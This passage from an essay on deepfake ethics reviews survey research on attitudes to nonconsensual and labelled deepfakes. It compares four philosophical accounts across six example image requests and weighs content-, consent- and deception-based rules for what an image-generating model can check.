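Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked whether labelling a deepfake makes it more acceptable. In their main study, a representative sample of American adults judged nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for making them. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. For other deepfakes, a label made a substantial difference, and people objected more when the video showed something disreputable, such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as sharing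 a real intimate video without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

These results suggest that a visible notice makes a fake political speech much more acceptable to the public, but barely changes opinion of a fake nude. Kirkpatrick's claim that a label never removes the wrong therefore matches public opinion on sexual fakes but not on others. Kugler and Pace similarly would treat pornographic fakes like other nonconsensual pornography, and think American law can probably restrict other fakes only through defamation.

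Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States about creating and sharing hypothetical deepfakes of them. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making one without their consent, and opposed sharing even more, especially if the content was sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought out such content. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender and with who the imagined creator was.

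This supports Öhman's guess that people object to the creation itself. The test is imperfect, because respondents had no assurance that the file could never leak, and some may have opposed creation because it usually comes before sharing.

A larger survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents generally considered deepfake pornography harmful, 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to taking part in it. The survey predates Grok's edit button, and people probably under-report conduct they expect others to condemn.

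Disapproval is less uniform when people talk among themselves. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Many replies offered support or moral reflection, but others played down the harm or expressed fascination with the technology. Forum discussions can't show how common each attitude is, but they do show that someone who confesses to making a pornographic deepfake can find people who will excuse it.

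### Six requests

The table applies four of these views to six requests. It assumes that the user is honest about the purpose and that nobody has given explicit permission. Öhman wrote only about pornography, so most verdicts in that column extend the argument to other cases.

| Request | de Ruiter | Öhman | Rini and Cohen | Kirkpatrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a head of state as a baby | Acceptable, because it isn't realistic | Acceptable, unless it fits a pattern of belittling a group | Acceptable; there is nothing to deny | Acceptable if drawn by hand, less clear if generated |
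| Realistic photograph of a politician's invented arrest | Wrong; a label removes only the deception | No verdict | Wrong, because it forces a denial | Wrong, even with a label |
| Swimwear edit of a colleague | Wrong if the colleague would object | Wrong, as part of a degrading practice | Wrong, as a form of domination | Wrong, even in private |
| Dead civil-rights leader in a school film | Acceptable if relatives agree and pupils know it is fake | Acceptable | Mostly acceptable; relatives may have to respond | Needs permission, but it is unclear whose |
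| Late grandmother brought to life for the family | Acceptable if relatives agree and she hadn't refused | Acceptable | Acceptable, with some risk to the family's memories | Needs permission, but it is unclear whose |
| Affectionate joke image of a friend | Acceptable if the friend wouldn't mind | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless the friend has to explain it | A realistic one is wrong without permission |

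The swimwear edit is wrong on all four views, but their reasons lead to different results if the facts change. If the colleague is a man, like the co-worker in the Reuters test of Grok, Öhman's objection becomes much weaker and the other three objections don't change. If the colleague instead asked for the picture, for a swimming club poster, De Ruiter and Kirkpatrick would see nothing wrong with it.

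The accounts disagree about labels in the case of the invented arrest. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, doubts that deepfakes are especially good at producing believable political falsehoods, and thinks their power to do major harm depends heavily on conditions in countries with a sophisticated press. If that is right, the deception is less serious than it looks. Rini and Cohen's objection still applies, because a politician may have to answer a picture that most people disbelieve. Having to answer it is a fairly small harm to a president with a press office, and a larger one to a school board candidate, whose denial may be their only publicity that month.

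The hard question with the school film is who may speak for the dead. De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who are best placed to know what the person wanted. A Florida museum that greets visitors with an artificial Salvador Dalí got permission from the Dalí Foundation in Spain, since the artist had no surviving relatives. King's family objected to Sora's videos of him but might well feel differently about a careful lesson. However, a rule that always required the family's consent would let heirs veto an honest film about an ancestor's crimes.

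The teacher also has to be honest with the class. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025) defines dishonesty as intentionally distorting the facts as one understands them. In its example, Doug makes a deepfake of Ethel laughing at racist jokes, and Hank believes the video and posts it. Hank misleads people but isn't dishonest, because he isn't distorting anything he knows. By this standard, a teacher who tells the class that the film is a reconstruction is honest about the footage, but could still be dishonest by inventing a speech for the leader and letting pupils quote it as real.

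In the grandmother's case, the people asking for the video are also the people whose consent de Ruiter would seek, so nobody independent protects her wishes. Relatives can also disagree. Some people leave instructions, as the actor Robin Williams did when he barred the commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. Without instructions, a family has to judge what she would have liked. The experiments on doctored photographs suggest that grandchildren may also come to remember the invented scene as real. Making her smile in an old family photograph carries less of that risk than inventing a new conversation.

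De Ruiter and Kirkpatrick disagree most over the joke about the friend. The husband's talk-show video of his wife is a realistic simulation made without her permission, so on a strict reading of Kirkpatrick it wronged her even if she loved it. Kirkpatrick could answer that spouses and friends give each other standing permission for such jokes. That is plausible, but it amounts to asking whether the person would mind, which is de Ruiter's test.

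### What a model can check

A system can measure realism, nudity and sexual posing in the finished picture, which is enough to apply de Ruiter's limit to hyper-realistic footage. It can't determine whether the person would object, but it can predict this fairly well from the content, since hardly anyone wants a fake arrest photograph of themselves or a colleague editing them into a bikini. The prediction fails for pictures whose cruelty only the target would recognize, such as the one of the colleague eating lunch alone.

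A system can check a user's intent only when the user reveals it, as the Reuters reporters did when they told Grok that they wanted to degrade someone. It can only partly judge whether an image will deceive people, because it never sees the caption that will accompany the image.

Rini and Cohen's forced denial is easier to predict than it sounds. If a realistic picture amounts to a serious accusation against a recognisable person, that person will have to respond, and a model can recognise the accusation without knowing whether anyone will believe it.

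Öhman's concern is the only one that a provider can judge better than a philosopher. It is about a practice, which can't be seen in a single request, but a company can measure how many of its undressing requests target women and how quickly those requests are increasing. xAI could have seen the pattern on X within days.

Kirkpatrick's condition is easy to check, because the system can always detect when it is processing an uploaded face. It is not very useful by itself, because holiday edits, passport photographs and the family's video of the grandmother also use uploaded faces. To separate the permitted uses from the rest, the system would need a record of permission, such as Sora's face scan, which neither the dead nor a friend who is supposed to be surprised can provide.

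### Deciding by content, by consent or by deception

A provider that decides by content, as X did with its clothing rule, doesn't have to rely on what users say about permission. A rule against sexualised edits and realistic false accusations would refuse two of the six requests, the swimwear picture and the fake arrest, and allow the rest. These decisions agree with de Ruiter and with Rini and Cohen on all six, if the relatives and the friend don't object. The rule also fits Kugler and Pace's finding that people condemn sexual fakes however they are labelled.

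Kirkpatrick's copied scene is the best objection to this approach. The copy and the original show the same thing, but only one wrongs the actor, so the content can't be what makes the depiction wrong. A content rule also blocks the swimming club's poster and allows an edit that removes a woman's headscarf. Its defenders can reply that the rule may still prevent many wrongful depictions, just as a speed limit prevents much dangerous driving without identifying which driving is dangerous.

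An account based on consent explains the cases that one based on content gets wrong. The same swimwear picture of a colleague is a favour or an abuse depending on whether the colleague asked for it. Each person decides for themselves what embarrasses them, so companies don't have to guess, and unknown people get the same protection as film stars.

But a consent rule lets powerful people block satire, as Sora's did. Newspapers don't ask politicians before publishing photographs of real arrests, and critics shouldn't have to ask before mocking them. Defenders of consent can limit the requirement, as Benn does by concentrating on pornography. The provider then needs a content rule to decide when consent is required, and requiring consent still doesn't block a fake of the extremist politician, because he consents to it.

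Judging depictions by whether they deceive gives critics much more freedom. The cartoon, the labelled school film and the friend's joke are all acceptable without anyone's permission, and the rule resembles the legal test for parody. It also focuses on what is new about the technology, its ability to produce fakes that, unlike cartoons, can be mistaken for real videos. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people could not tell deepfakes from real videos better than chance and overestimated their ability to do so.

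A rule against deception would not protect the colleague in the swimwear picture, though, if everyone in the office knows the picture is fake and laughs at it anyway. Mahr (2026) notes in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that a growing body of research attributes the main harm of sexual deepfakes to making and circulating them without consent, rather than to fooling viewers. When @Grok replied to a woman's photograph with an edited version, anyone reading the thread could see what she had really been wearing.
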